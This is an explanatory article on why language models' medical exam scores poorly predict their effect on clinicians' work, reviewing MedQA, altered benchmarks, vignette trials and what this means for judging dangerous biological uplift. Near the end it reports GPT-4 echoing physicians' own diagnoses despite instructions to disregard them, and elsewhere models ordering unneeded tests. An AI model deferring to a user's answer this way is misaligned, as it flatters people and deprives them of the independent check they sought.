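# Why medical exam scores of language models poorly predict their effect on clinical work, and what that implies for judging dangerous uplift

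## Exam scores, effects on work, and the difference between them

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that learns from vast amounts of text to write text of its own. Researchers have mostly tested the medical ability of these models with multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. The best models now answer about 95% correctly, compared with 87% for human experts. But when researchers compared the work of clinicians who used such models with the work of those who didn't, the gains were small, mixed or absent. The same gap between test scores and effects on work matters in biology, where developers use tests of knowledge to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm.

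### The licensing exam and MedQA

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) consists of three exams called Steps. The American Medical Association's *What is the USMLE®?* describes Step 1 as a test of basic science, Step 2 as a test of the clinical knowledge a doctor needs under supervision, and Step 3 as a test of readiness to treat patients independently. State medical boards use the results when they decide whom to license, according to the USMLE program. The pass mark reflects a fixed level of proficiency, so no set share of candidates has to fail, and USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting* puts it at roughly 60% of questions correct. In 2025, 91% of examinees from US schools granting the MD degree passed Step 1, according to USMLE's *Performance Data*.

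The usual question, as USMLE's *Step 1 Formats & Questions* explains, describes one patient and offers four or more answers, of which exactly one is best. An invented example:

> A 58-year-old man comes to the clinic because of severe pain in his right big toe that began last night. Six weeks ago he started taking hydrochlorothiazide for high blood pressure. The joint is red, swollen and very tender. Fluid from the joint contains needle-shaped, negatively birefringent crystals. Which of the following best explains how the drug contributed to his condition?
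>
> (A) It reduces the kidney's excretion of uric acid
> (B) It increases the loss of calcium in the urine
> (C) It weakens the immune response to bacteria
> (D) It damages the cartilage of small joints

The answer is A. To reach it, a candidate has to recognize gout from the crystals and connect it to what the drug does in the kidney. But much of the work has been done before the question begins. Somebody has asked the man about new medicines, drawn fluid from his joint and examined it under a microscope. The correct answer is also listed among the options.

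MedQA is a collection of such questions for testing computers. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, gathered 12,723 American questions in English from real and mock exams that were free to read online, along with larger sets in Chinese. They deleted one wrong option from each American question to leave four, so random guessing should score 25%, and set 1,273 of the questions aside for testing. Of 100 questions sampled from the American set, 98 described a patient and two asked for a bare fact. MedQA covers only the multiple-choice part of the exam, while Step 3 also includes simulated cases that count towards the result.

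### How the scores rose

In 2020 the best system that Jin and colleagues built, a language model trained on biomedical papers, scored 36.7%. A search engine that matched the words of the question to passages in medical textbooks scored 36.1%. Two years later Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.2%, above the usual pass mark, and *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reported 86.5% for its successor, Med-PaLM 2.

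Part of the later rise came from better prompting. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 78.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4 when it was given only the question. A GPT-4 model reached 90.2% with a procedure called Medprompt, which supplied similar worked examples, had the model reason step by step, and took a majority vote over several runs with the answer options shuffled. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for such efforts to get the best answer a model can produce. OpenAI's later model o1-preview, which was trained to reason before it answers, scored 96.0% without these techniques.

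That was in 2024, and the top score has hardly moved since. In April 2026, o1 still led the testing company Vals AI's leaderboard, *MedQA*, with 96.5%, a fraction of a point ahead of much newer models. The company no longer runs the test on new releases because their scores are too close together to distinguish them. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran fourteen models in September 2026. All fourteen cleared 60%, and the best two tied at 94.7%. The near-maximum scores are particular to this exam. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the best model got 83.8%, below the 90% the paper gives for human experts.

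These figures are less reliable than they look. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 43.3% on MedQA questions in Vals AI's test and 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's. A gap that large almost certainly comes from how the two teams ran and graded the test.

### Two quantities

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, and a benchmark score is the share of them that a model answers correctly on its own. Written as a probability, it is

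P(correct | model alone, complete question).

The bar means "given that", and both conditions after it matter. The model answers the question directly, with no person in between, and the question already contains every finding needed to answer it.

The effect of access is a difference between two groups of people:

E[result | tool] − E[result | comparator].

E stands for the expected (average) value. The result can be any outcome of interest, such as the share of correct diagnoses or the share of patients who recover. The comparator is whatever the people without the tool use instead, such as web search or a medical reference work. It is easy to forget the comparator, and using a different one can change the answer completely.

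The table uses 100 written cases and two invented groups to show how far a model's exam score can differ from its effect on work. It assumes, generously, that the model always sees the complete case. It also assumes that the person ends up giving either the answer they would have given anyway or the model's. Access to the model can then change a result in only two ways. The person gains a case when they would have been wrong, the model is right, and they take its advice. They lose a case when they would have been right, the model is wrong, and they take its advice.

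| Out of 100 cases | Physicians with a model that scores 95% | Laypeople with a model that scores 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Person right without the tool | 80 | 30 |
| Person wrong, model right | 18 | 45 |
| Cases gained by taking the advice | 2 | 36 |
| Person right, model wrong | 3 | 5 |
| Cases lost by taking the advice | 2 | 4 |
| Person right with the tool | 80 | 62 |
| Effect of access | 0 | +32 |

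The physicians have the better model but gain nothing from it. In 18 cases the model was right and they were wrong, but they rejected its answer in 16. The two cases they gained were offset by two in which they abandoned a correct answer because of the model. Copying all its answers would have given them a net gain of 15. The laypeople have a much weaker model, but they know little, so its answers are often right where theirs are wrong, and they usually accept them.

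In this arithmetic, the score does limit how much the model can change the results. Physicians who get 80 cases right alone can gain at most 20, and if the model errs on 5 cases, they can lose at most 5. For the laypeople, the limits are a gain of 70 and a loss of 30. Where the result falls between those limits depends on which cases the model gets wrong and what people do with its advice, and the benchmark measures neither. If users leave out half the details when they describe a case, even the limits no longer hold, because the model is answering a different question from the one it was scored on.

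The effect depends on the comparator as much as on the model. If the laypeople's alternative were a telephone line to a nurse, and they got 65 cases right with the nurse's help, the effect of the same tool used by the same people would be −3 cases.

People who work on dangerous capabilities usually call the effect of access to AI "uplift", but they use the word loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several uses. The research organisation RAND has used it to mean any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute has tied it to harmful tasks carried out by bad actors, and OpenAI has applied it to the difference between one version of a model and the next, with no human involved. The most useful sense is the effect of access to an AI model on what a person can accomplish, which may be zero or negative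 even though the word suggests an increase. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines uplift as only the increase beyond what conventional tools already allow.

### Estimating an effect of access

A doctor cannot see the same patient for the first time both with and without the tool. Researchers therefore compare a group that uses the tool with one that does not, and how far we can trust the difference depends on how they form the groups.

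In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the tool. The two groups then differ in skill, motivation and everything else only by chance, so the tool caused any difference in results larger than chance would produce.

A cluster-randomized trial randomly assigns whole groups, such as all patients of one clinician or all staff of one clinic, to use the tool or not. This helps when people would otherwise share the tool or what they learned from it, which would improve the control group's results and shrink the measured effect. But the estimate is less precise because patients of the same doctor resemble one another, so a thousand visits to twenty doctors provide less information than a thousand unrelated visits.

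An observational study compares people who chose to use the tool with people who did not. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, early adopters tend to be already more skilled or motivated, so their better results may have nothing to do with the tool.

Even in a randomized study, the control group can gain access to a language model once the study is under way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that people in a control group can use a commercial chatbot after hours. Drug trials seldom have this problem because control patients cannot easily get the drug themselves.

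In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 with their usual resources or the usual resources alone. They estimated that GPT-4 raised diagnostic reasoning scores by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. A confidence interval is a range of effects compatible with the data; if the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true effect. This interval includes zero, so the trial did not establish a benefit. It also includes a gain of 8 points, so the trial did not rule out a benefit, which readers often overlook.

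The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Goh and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.4 for a correct final diagnosis, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.8. The improvement in accuracy that 1.4 represents depends on how accurate the control group is. If half of the control group's diagnoses are right, it means a rise from 50% to about 58%. If 90% are right, it means a rise to about 93%.

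Studies also differ in what they measure. A process measure records how the work was done, such as whether the treatment plan in the notes was appropriate, while an outcome measure records what happened to the patient. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports both, from a study that OpenAI helped to fund in clinics in Nairobi, where a random half of the clinicians received a tool built on an OpenAI model. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. When staff telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of that group were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. These findings are compatible because most patients in primary care recover even when the notes contain errors, so it takes a very large trial to detect an improvement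 in outcomes, while a smaller one can detect an improvement in process. But a better process matters mainly because it is expected to help patients, and whether it does needs separate evidence.

### Who has to make the judgement

A hospital wants to know whether its own staff, with their own records and time pressure, will do better with the tool than with what they have now. Often it cannot choose the model with the highest score. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that patient data generally may not leave an institution's control, which pushes hospitals towards small models that run on their own machines. The small models in their study scored between 67.5% and 94.0% on MedQA. A hospital can use these scores to rule out the weakest models, but it cannot tell from them whether any of the others is worth installing.

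Adam Mahdi, senior author of a trial in which nearly 1,300 people worked through medical scenarios, argues in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that standardised tests are not enough, and that AI systems need testing with real users just as new medicines need clinical trials. On that view, before a product reaches the public, regulators would need evidence of its harms as well as its benefits, including for users who may not know which symptoms to mention.

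Evaluators of dangerous capabilities, at AI companies and in government institutes, hope to find no effect. Many developers have safety frameworks with thresholds, levels of capability at which a model needs extra scrutiny or safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes that thresholds for biology are hard to set and evaluate. The evaluators want to know whether a novice with the model can do something dangerous that a novice with a web browser cannot. The Forum is co-funding a laboratory trial of that kind, described in its *Latest from the FMF*, in which beginners attempt a multi-step biological procedure with either an AI model or the internet alone. Such a trial may need to measure more than whether the model helped. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points along the procedure, which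 would show where the model helped.

A hospital that reads too much into a high score wastes money and perhaps harms patients. An evaluator can make the opposite mistake, concluding from medicine that high scores often have little practical effect and therefore approving a model. That mistake may be more serious, because the physicians in the table gained nothing partly because they were already good, while the novices who worry an evaluator are closer to the laypeople in the other column. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* asks developers to publish results for people alone, the model alone, and people with the model, together with confidence intervals. The model's results alone are not enough to work out the effect of access.

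## Checking what a medical benchmark score measures

A benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its users say it measures, is worth checking before anyone recruits people for a trial. The medical licensing exam has reasonably good construct validity for people. A candidate who knows why a diuretic can cause gout has usually also spent years learning to question and examine patients, and state boards require supervised hospital work before they grant a full licence. A language model can answer a question about gout correctly without having any of these other skills, so the same score supports a narrower conclusion about the model.

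The newest models hardly ever miss a question on some medical exams, including MedQA. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 171 of 172 rheumatology questions from a specialty-training exam, according to *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), and several other models also disagreed with the official answer to the one it missed. But most exam questions, like the one about gout, supply the relevant facts and list the right answer among the options. The model may also have read the question during training, and it loses no marks if it would have ordered ten needless tests for the patient. Researchers therefore alter the exam to see whether the score drops.

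### Clues in the answer options

The simplest alteration is to delete the answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with 2,576 exam questions, had fourteen models write free-text answers, and used another model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the official one. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. It fell most for the two MedGemma models, which Google built for medicine.

That fall probably overstates how much the models' scores depend on the answer options. Many exam questions ask for the best next step, and without the options several steps may be defensible, but the answer key credits only one. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, even though they had chosen questions that looked answerable without options. Of the 1,200 answers they gave medical experts to grade, the experts set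 aside 167 because the question was unclear or invalid.

Lasik and colleagues also altered questions whose options combined several statements ("C and D are correct"), so that the model had to name the exact set of true statements. The best of 21 models lost 28.4 percentage points on the English versions of the altered exams and 31 on the Polish ones. Part of the drop arises because blindly guessing an exact set succeeds much less often than the one time in five expected when guessing among five options.

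Multiple-choice options also let a model answer correctly for bad reasons. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), small open models had to explain their verdict on every option in questions from the Spanish residency exam. In 38% of its correct answers, Qwen3-8B rejected one of the wrong options for a wrong reason. The larger Gemma-3-27B did so in 13%. Both figures are somewhat too high because the automated grader could misread explanations of negatively worded options. The models were no less confident in these answers than in their soundly reasoned ones, so a user could not have told them apart by asking how sure the model was.

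### When no listed answer is right

A real patient may have a disease that is not on any list of options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. A model with the relevant medical knowledge should rule out the other options.

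All six models did worse on the altered questions, by 9 to 38 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only two that reason at length before answering, lost least, falling from 93% to 84% and from 96% to 79%. Llama-3.3-70B lost most, falling from 81% to 43%. All six models date from early 2025 or before. Nearly all leading models now reason before they answer, so current ones would probably lose less. Bedi and colleagues also didn't test physicians on the altered questions, and physicians might have done worse on them too. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes a different test that physicians did take, with questions meant to catch a solver who sticks to the usual pattern. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, again from an older generation, got 52%.

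Scoring rules add to the problem. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese licensing questions, counts a refusal to answer as an error, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. When the benchmark's developers removed the picture that a question depended on, OpenAI's GPT-5 models occasionally replied that the figure was missing. They got no credit, although that would have been the correct reply on a ward.

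### Whether the model has seen the questions

Many websites reproduce the MedQA questions, so training data taken from the web probably includes many of them. Researchers call this contamination. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for it by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four.

A model can sometimes reconstruct a question without remembering it. If the answer options are four gout drugs, for example, the patient probably has gout. More importantly, accuracy held up on the questions that the models could not reconstruct, where it should have dropped if memory had produced the scores. Lasik and colleagues likewise found little evidence of contamination in the Polish exams, although scores fell steeply when they changed the format. On present evidence, contamination is a smaller problem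 than format, but the surest precaution against it is to use new questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose questions researchers can regenerate for each round of testing.

### Facts that someone else selected

The exam's most important simplification is that it supplies the facts. In a study reported by Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, researchers gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages. When given all the facts, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Technology Networks, but the models did poorly at the earlier steps, such as listing the diagnoses worth testing for.

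In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* a little at a time. After roughly the first 40 words of a case, which typically runs to about 1,080, GPT-5's list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in 42% of cases, though its first choice was right in only 12%. The journal had published these cases after GPT-5's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized them. Buckley and colleagues suspect that it matches an age, a sex and a symptom to a typical disease, and that the marking schemes reward a sensible generic answer. Such a test does not measure whether the model would revise its opinion when a new fact contradicted it.

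The problem also affects tests that involve physicians. Goh and colleagues scored the physicians in their trial of GPT-4 with a 19-point scheme. Buckley and colleagues marked four cases with that scheme, and GPT-5 had at least 80% of the points after about 40 words in each.

### KlinikeBench

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, make the model gather the facts itself. Thirty-five clinicians from Canada and China wrote 333 cases. A second language model plays the patient from a script, and the model under test has 32 turns in which to ask questions, order examinations and record a diagnosis. It passes a case only if

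D × W × A × H = 1,

where each letter is 1 for success and 0 for failure. D stands for a correct diagnosis, W for completing every action that the case's author required, such as ordering a particular test, A for getting the details of those actions right, and H for asking about every topic the author marked as essential. One omission makes the product zero.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | All required actions completed | Essential topics covered (average) | Passed |
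|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 53.2% | 73.5% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.4% | 13.8% | 87.8% | 8.1% |

None of the 31 models did better than Claude Opus 5, which scored 29.4%. A single missed item fails a case, so this score doesn't mean that the model mishandles seven patients in ten. The median case has four essential topics and five required actions. A doctor who got each of these and the diagnosis right 90% of the time would pass only about 35% of such cases if the errors were independent (0.9 to the tenth power). Another competent clinician might also have required different tests. Fang and colleagues compare the models with one another and not with physicians, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

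Despite these doubts, the diagnosis rate is a poor measure of performance on the rest of the assessment. GPT-5.3-codex diagnosed 84.4% of cases correctly but completed all the required actions in only 8.7%.

The benchmark also tests whether it matters who gathers the facts. Fang and colleagues gave some models the patient's full history at once and asked for a diagnosis. GPT-5.4 got about 67% right and DeepSeek V4 Pro 64%. When the two models had to interview the patient, GPT-5.4 rose to 80% and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell to 29%. They could also order tests during the interview, which may be why GPT-5.4 improved. A buyer who compared the models only on complete histories would have thought them nearly equal.

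### Med Evidence Bench

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models at three levels. Physicians split the ideal answer to each item into points, weighted them by clinical importance, and linked every medical claim to a passage in a guideline or similar source. A model's score is the share of the available points it earns, and an answer with a safety-critical error earns nothing.

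| Level | What the model receives | Scores of the ten models | Rank of Baichuan-M4 | Rank of OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge (319 items) | A multiple-choice question that names the guideline | 0.975–0.997 | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |
| Standardized scenarios (852) | A short case with a stated question and only the facts needed | 0.292–0.658 | 1 | 7 |
| Real-world scenarios (365) | A patient's complete laboratory report, with the problem unstated | 0.182–0.447 | 2 | 1 |

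On the laboratory reports, the models usually spotted the relevant findings, with a mean score of 0.770 for that step. They scored only 0.165 for matching the findings to evidence and 0.160 for recommending what to do next. The evidence score is partly unfair, because models had to name a source, most often a Chinese guideline, when the instructions asked only for an interpretation of the case. There is less reason to discount the recommendation score. Longer answers score about 0.058 higher per 1,000 characters, but that effect is small compared with the drop between levels. The levels also differ in format and marking, so the drop does not measure difficulty alone. No physicians took this test either.

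The rankings matter more to somebody choosing a model. At the guideline level, at most seven questions separated the best model from the worst, so the order there is close to noise. Between the other two levels, the rank correlation was 0.19, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73, so the result is compatible with anything from a partial reversal to fairly strong agreement. In KlinikeBench, Fang and colleagues kept the task the same and found that the order stayed broadly stable when they replaced the simulated patient or the model that judged the questions asked. Zhao and colleagues changed the task itself, as a hospital does when it moves from an exam to its own patients.

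### Tests that cost the model nothing

A model that would order every possible test scores as well on an exam as one that would order only the tests a patient needs. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI* that measured this difference in dollars. Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the presenting information from 200 real outpatient and emergency notes, asked for a treatment plan, and priced each plan at Medicare rates. The AI plans averaged $314 per visit, 3.2 times the $97 average for the treating physicians' plans.

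TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that physicians ordered no tests in two thirds of visits, and that general-purpose models added tests to between 45% and 79% of those visits, depending on the model. The added tests were often routine blood panels. Telling the models to keep costs down narrowed the gap with physicians but did not close it, and the systems built for medicine did not order less than the others.

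Some of the extra care was justified. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included something the physician had left out. The physicians also had the advantage of having seen the patients, while the models had only the notes. Notes may not convey that a patient looks well and is clearly improving, and such a patient may not need a blood test.

Other results are more favorable to the models. The Hebrew article *Language models only rarely recommend unnecessary tests* (Blizovsky, 2026) describes an Israeli study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which six commercial models recommended unnecessary tests in only 5.4% of cases, mostly on matters where physicians disagree. Both findings can be true, since a test can add to the bill without counting as unnecessary. Medical Economics describes a Microsoft system that worked through 56 difficult cases on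 a budget of $8,000. It reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, at 19.1% lower cost per case. But difficult cases call for many tests, so they offer little chance to see whether a model would order tests for someone who needs none.

A benchmark can easily measure cost as well as accuracy. *MedAction* (2026) prices every test a model orders. On 100 hard cases, its own model diagnosed 70% correctly at about $1,011 per case, while OpenAI's o3-mini diagnosed 62% correctly at $1,162. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown that the more accurate model also cost less per case.

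### What doctors actually ask

A benchmark can avoid all these faults and still test the wrong things. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarizes an October 2026 *JAMA* paper on 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, a medical system that also appears in Med Evidence Bench. Of their queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Diagnosis is the largest category in Med Evidence Bench, with 34.6% of items, and every case in KlinikeBench requires a diagnosis. The categories do not match exactly, but benchmarks appear to give diagnosis more weight than clinicians' queries do.

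That doesn't prove the benchmarks wrong, because queries only show what clinicians choose to look up, and a doctor who is confidently mistaken about a diagnosis has no reason to ask. The study also found that clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty. They have more to learn from a good answer in those fields and are less likely to recognize a bad one, so the model's accuracy on those questions is especially important.

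### Models alone on real emergency records

The best evidence that high scores are not mostly a product of the exam format comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, which Brodeur and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. They gave OpenAI's o1 the written notes on real patients at a Boston emergency department. According to Harrison's *AI in the Emergency Department*, the model identified the correct diagnosis or something very close to it in 67% of cases when given the notes made as patients first arrived. The two physicians used for comparison did so in 50% and 55% of cases.

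There were no answer options to choose from, and the model is very unlikely to have seen the records before because they are private to the hospital. When Buckley and colleagues regraded the answers automatically, o1 did about as well as the physicians from arrival to admission. The automated grader had learned from physicians' scores in the earlier studies, so this result is not a fully independent confirmation. Even so, o1, which newer models have since surpassed, at least matched physicians on real patients' records.

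The result has limits. Two physicians are a small comparison group, and the model, as Harrison points out, worked entirely from text and never saw how breathless or frightened a patient was. Somebody in the department had already talked to the patient and decided what to write down. The model still did well after Brodeur and colleagues removed the answer options and the risk of contamination, but it did not have to select the facts itself, a task that several models in KlinikeBench did badly.

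### How far a test without users can go

KlinikeBench does not give the model a complete question, and Med Evidence Bench and the cost study require more of a correct answer, but in all three the model still works alone.

Simulated patients have failed to predict how real users fare with a chatbot, even though clinicians can find them realistic. Thirty clinicians rated KlinikeBench's simulated patients 3.76 out of 5 for human-likeness, slightly above the 3.45 they gave to dialogues adapted from real consultations. Simulated patients also cannot show what a physician will do when the model disagrees with the physician. Buckley and colleagues reproduced the scores from earlier trials with an automated grader, but they accept that measuring the effect on human decisions still requires human participants.

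A hospital could still run candidate models on its own past records and compare their answers with its doctors'. This would show the most that each model could have helped or hurt on those cases, provided the doctors had given it the same information that is in the records. It would not show how often the doctors would have taken the model's advice.

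## Testing physicians with and without the model on written cases

To learn how often doctors take a model's advice, and whether it helps them, researchers have to study doctors working with the model. The cheapest way is to use vignettes, which are written patient cases prepared for a test or study. No patient is at risk, every participant sees the same cases, and the researchers already know the diagnosis. By mid-2026, dozens of studies had compared physicians with and without a language model, mostly in simulated settings like this. The model helped a little on average, but individual results ranged from no gain to a very large one.

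### How a vignette trial works

Goh and colleagues tested physicians with and without GPT-4 and estimated that access raised diagnostic reasoning scores by 2 percentage points. They chose six cases from a pool of 105, all based on real patients, that an earlier study of diagnostic software had used. They left out simple cases, where a tool has no room to help, and extremely rare diseases. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have memorized them. The researchers also replaced terms that give the diagnosis away to anyone who knows them. For example, they described "livedo reticularis" as a lacy red and purple rash.

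The researchers then recruited 50 physicians through email lists at three American academic medical centers and paid them up to $200 each. Of these, 26 were attendings (fully trained doctors) and 24 were residents (doctors still in specialty training). Volunteers from teaching hospitals may know more medicine than the average doctor, or like AI more. That limits whom the result applies to, but it does not bias the comparison between physicians with and without the model. The sample was also small. The researchers planned for a good chance of detecting a difference of 8 points, so they could easily have missed a true gain of 3 or 4.

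Attendings and residents were randomized separately (stratified randomization). Each group of 25 had 13 attendings and 12 residents. With so few people, a simple draw could have put most of the experienced doctors in one group.

Both groups could use their usual resources, such as Google or UpToDate, an online medical reference, and one group also had GPT-4. The trial therefore measured what GPT-4 adds to those resources. The effect would probably have been larger if the control group had worked from memory, but that result would have been of little use to a hospital whose doctors already have UpToDate.

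Each doctor had one hour for up to six cases and was told to put quality before quantity. The typical participant finished five. Time spent questioning the model left less for the remaining cases. The main score measured only the quality of the finished answers, so using GPT-4 to work faster would not have raised it. Goh and colleagues recorded time separately and estimated that GPT-4 saved 82 seconds per case, with an interval from 195 seconds saved to 31 seconds lost.

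For each case, the participants filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Two physicians scored each grid without knowing which group it came from, because a grader who expects AI to help may unintentionally score its users too generously. The final diagnosis earns at most 2 of the 19 points, so a doctor can name the right disease and still score badly by leaving boxes empty.

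Finally, the researchers had GPT-4 do the cases alone. They pasted in each case with a prompt they had refined beforehand, ran it three times, and mixed the answers in with the physicians' for grading. This third arm, though not a randomized group of people, allows a comparison between the model and the physicians on the same cases with the same scoring, which a MedQA score cannot provide.

### A model that outscored its users

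GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who could use it and 74% for physicians who could not. After statistical adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30. Physicians with access gained about an eighth of that difference.

All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived consulted the model; three other transcripts were lost to technical faults. But 16 of the 25 physicians had used language models less than once a month or never, and all of them had to write their own questions, whereas the researchers had refined the prompt used to test the model alone. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help. The estimated gain was 5 points among regular users (interval −7 to 16) and −0.5 among the rest (−8 to 7), but the intervals are too wide to tell whether the groups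 differed.

The physicians may also have read a correct answer and rejected it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured this with exam-style dermatology questions. Physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to the model's correct one only 64.3% of the time.

Some of the 16 points probably reflect how completely the grid was filled in more than knowledge, since a language model fills in every box and a doctor with five cases to finish may not. GPT-5 scored high under the same scheme after reading only the opening of each case, which strengthens this suspicion. GPT-4 very likely could have helped these physicians, but the trial gives only a rough idea of how much.

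### Management decisions

The same group ran a second trial on management, meaning decisions about whether to test, treat or wait. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, randomly assigned 92 physicians to GPT-4 plus their usual resources or to the usual resources alone. Management questions often have no single right answer. A 2-centimeter nodule found by chance in the lung may call for an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, or for repeated scans if the patient has only a few years to live for other reasons. For each of the five cases, a panel of five experts therefore wrote a scoring scheme that credited every answer they considered reasonable. The physicians received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers when new facts arrived, which is closer to practice than seeing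 the whole case at once.

The physicians scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it. A score of 43% is not a failing mark, because the scoring schemes listed far more good answers than anyone would write down in ten minutes.

The scoring is also the main reason to doubt the gain. Physicians lost no points for wrong answers, so listing more ideas could only raise their scores, and language models produce long lists easily. When the researchers adjusted for the length of the answers, the gain fell to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). Which figure to believe depends on why the answers were longer. If GPT-4 reminded physicians of things that mattered, such as how the patient would get home, the adjustment removes part of a real benefit. If physicians padded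 their answers with its text, 3.7 is closer to the truth.

One reviewer, who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4, rated every response for the harm it might do. The share that could have caused severe harm was 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without. By this measure, the higher scores with GPT-4 did not come with safer decisions, although severe errors were too rare for a trial of this size to detect a modest change. The physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case.

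Some questions in the second trial asked for diagnostic decisions, and on those the gain was 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0), about twice the gain on management questions. The two trials therefore don't show that GPT-4 helps with management and not with diagnosis. Their results may also be consistent with each other, because a true gain of about 5 points would lie inside both intervals, although the scales differ.

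### Consulting the model first or second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues followed up on the disappointing 2024 result in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They kept the six cases and the 19-point scheme but changed the tool. They gave GPT-4 written instructions to analyze the case itself, compare its list of diagnoses with the physician's, mark where the two agreed, and comment on each diagnosis. Of 70 physicians, 27 saw the model's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources, and then revised their answers after reading the model's analysis.

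The physicians who answered before seeing the model's analysis scored 75%, then 82% after they saw it. Those who saw the analysis before answering scored 85%, and GPT-4 alone averaged 87%.

No group worked without the model throughout. The second-opinion group's gain of 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) comes from comparing the same people before and after they used the model, and a second look at a case may help by itself. The first-opinion group's gain of 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) is more reliable, because it comes from comparing their results with the other group's first answers, and the researchers had randomly assigned whole sessions of up to five physicians to one group or the other. People who know they'll get a second chance might put less effort into a first answer, but those first answers scored 75%, so close to the control group's 74% in 2024 that lower effort can hardly explain the gain.

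Overall, the order made no clear difference. Physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 3.0 percentage points higher (interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the study was large enough to detect only a difference of 10. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which account for 4 of the 19 points on the scoring scale, the same group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16). This is one of several subscores, so it is weaker evidence than a main result of the same size.

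Such a difference is plausible, though, because when the physician answered first, GPT-4 read that answer along with the case and tended to agree with it, despite instructions to disregard it. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them, and 3% of the time if it had gone first. A model influenced in this way is least useful when the physician is wrong. When the model answers first, the risk is that the physician will stick to whatever it proposed. This does little damage with a model that scores 87% on the cases, but it could do a lot with a worse one. Even in this study, physicians who revised their answers did worse on the diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases and better in 36%.

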